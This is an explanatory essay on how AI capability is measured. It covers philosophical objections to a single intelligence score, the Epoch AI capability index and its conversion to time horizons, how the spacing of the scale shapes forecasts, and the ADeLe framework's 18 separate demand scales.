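The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no amount of data would make a single scale of general intelligence objective. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments. To measure this ability with one number, someone has to divide the possible tasks into types and decide how much each type counts, and no choice of types and weights is uniquely correct. Equally reasonable formulas might give the same system very different scores.

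Suppose a person scores 90% on visual puzzles and 30% on science questions, while an AI scores 50% and 80%. If both tests count equally, the AI leads by 65% to 60%. If puzzles count for 60% of the total, the person leads by 66% to 62%. We cannot tell from the scores alone which weighting is right.

The index has weights too, although nobody chooses most of them directly. They depend partly on which benchmarks researchers have built and which models have been tested on them. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would about double the influence of its questions, without changing any question or answer.

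A single number nevertheless describes AI models fairly well when they are compared only with each other. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the method explains an average of 81% of the variation in results. The exceptions often reflect specialisation. Anthropic's models tend to do better than predicted at programming and worse at GeoBench, while Google's show the opposite pattern. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

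A single score can be informative about people as well as AI, but it is difficult to place both on the same scale because abilities correlate differently in people than in AI.

A relationship that holds among AI models can fail badly for people, as time horizons show. Ho and colleagues found that a model with capability C has a predicted 50% time horizon of e^(3.69C − 4.58) minutes. For the Policy Lab's groups, this formula gives a horizon of about five seconds for the average human, three minutes for the skilled generalist and two hours for the domain expert. The Policy Lab's scale differs slightly from the original, but the difference is far too small to explain these results. An ordinary person may know less chemistry than a 2023 language model and still be able to work on a familiar job all afternoon.

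The philosophical objection is weaker when one side is better at everything being compared. If an AI scored higher than a group of people on all four of the Policy Lab's abilities, it would rank higher under any set of positive weights. The choice of weights can change the order only when each side leads on at least one ability, as was still the case in August 2026. Even a lead on all four would not show how the AI compared on skills that the benchmarks omit.

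### Steady on one axis, explosive on another

Ranking AI models correctly is easier than measuring the distances between them. The next table uses Ho and colleagues' formula to convert three models' capabilities into time horizons.

| Model | Capability | Gain | Implied time horizon | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | | 4 minutes | |
| o1-mini | 2.16 | 0.56 | 30 minutes | 26 minutes |
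| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 0.49 | 3 hours | 2.5 hours |

The second gain is slightly smaller than the first on the capability scale, but nearly six times as large in minutes. A graph of the same models would therefore show steady progress if it plotted capability and sharp acceleration if it plotted minutes.

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 points should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But the spacing comes from the S-shaped curve, which makes a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark equal to one from 73% to 88%. Another curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. If each benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, the data would determine little more than the order of the models.

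The spacing of the scale matters much more for forecasts than for past crossings. If a model overtook domain experts in 2025, stretching part of the scale cannot change the date, because the model is still above them. But a straight-line forecast depends on the spacing. At the pace of the 11 months from o1-mini to GPT-5, AI would need about three and a half more years to reach a capability of 4.53. If progress is measured in minutes instead, a straight-line forecast from the same period gives more than a thousand years.

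Nobody would use the second forecast, because time horizons have not grown by a constant number of minutes. Scores on the index have followed a much straighter line, which is a practical reason to extend that line even if the index's units have no deeper meaning. But trends can change, and this one appears to have done so once already. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% increase in the rate of progress to April 2024, and reports a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizons later that year.

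The tests also changed around that time. Newer benchmarks focus more on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills in which reasoning models improved most. They also separate models more sharply, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones. Part of the apparent acceleration could therefore come from joining two kinds of test. METR's suite also joins short, simple tasks to longer ones, so its agreement with the index is weaker confirmation than it seems.

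Simulations give another reason for caution about a change of pace. Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on artificial data that contained none, and it reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. They recommend using the method to flag possible changes for further investigation.

### ADeLe's 18 separate scales

ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels), developed by Zhou and colleagues, rates questions on 18 scales, most of them for cognitive skills, instead of using a single total. The ratings are based on what a question requires rather than how many AI models get it right. On most of the knowledge scales, for instance, level 1 means primary-school knowledge, level 3 high-school knowledge and level 5 graduate study or beyond. On the scale for spatial and physical reasoning, a level 3 task is to picture where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind.

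An AI model rated 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on all 18 scales, and people checked a sample of the ratings. Zhou and colleagues then tested other models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that don't require a higher level on any other scale. A model at level 4 in physics, the undergraduate level, should therefore correctly answer about half of the level 4 physics questions that require no more than level 4 on any other scale.

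This removes two weaknesses of the index, because a score now corresponds to a description of what the model can do and stays the same when new models join the comparison. The 18 ratings were also at least as good as other methods at predicting whether a model would answer a particular question correctly, and they held up better on unfamiliar kinds of questions. They showed that many benchmarks do not measure quite what their names suggest, because the questions also require other skills or leave out part of the named skill.

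Scores for 21 language models rose on every scale, mostly in a nearly straight line. Between mid-2023 and mid-2024, models overtook a good student of 13 or 14 wherever a comparison was possible. By 2025 the best models had passed level 5 on every scale. One scale measures how long a question would take a competent person, and each of its upper levels represents about ten times as long as the one below. Steady progress on that scale therefore means exponential growth in the length of tasks models can do, in line with METR's results.

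The comparison uses 183 questions from an international school test and the share of students who answered each correctly. The "good student", at roughly the top 20%, is a partly hypothetical student who is assumed to answer correctly every question that at least a fifth of real students got right and to fail all the others. A real student would miss some of the easier questions and get some of the harder ones right, so the line on the graph only approximates human performance.

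Separate scales have drawbacks too. ADeLe requires nearly 290,000 ratings for its current questions, and adding a new skill means rating every question again. It has no questions above level 5, so the strongest models' scores depend on how consistently they answer questions that are well within their ability. The tests use only text and allow no outside tools, and none of the 21 models tested are from Anthropic.

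The calculation also handles very uneven abilities poorly, although they are the reason for using separate scales. If a question requires level 4 mathematics and level 3 biology, a model that is excellent at mathematics but knows little biology will probably fail it. ADeLe will count that failure against the model's mathematics because mathematics is the question's highest demand.

Using 18 scales does not solve the spacing problem either. Except on the scale for time, the improvement from level 3 to level 4 is not guaranteed to be as large as that from level 4 to level 5. The human comparisons also go no further than schoolchildren. Researchers have tried to extend them to the whole world population, but the estimates are still too fragile to show where working adults or experts would fall. To measure how long AI takes to progress from the level of the median professional to that of the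 best, researchers would need to test both groups on enough of the same questions to place them on each scale.
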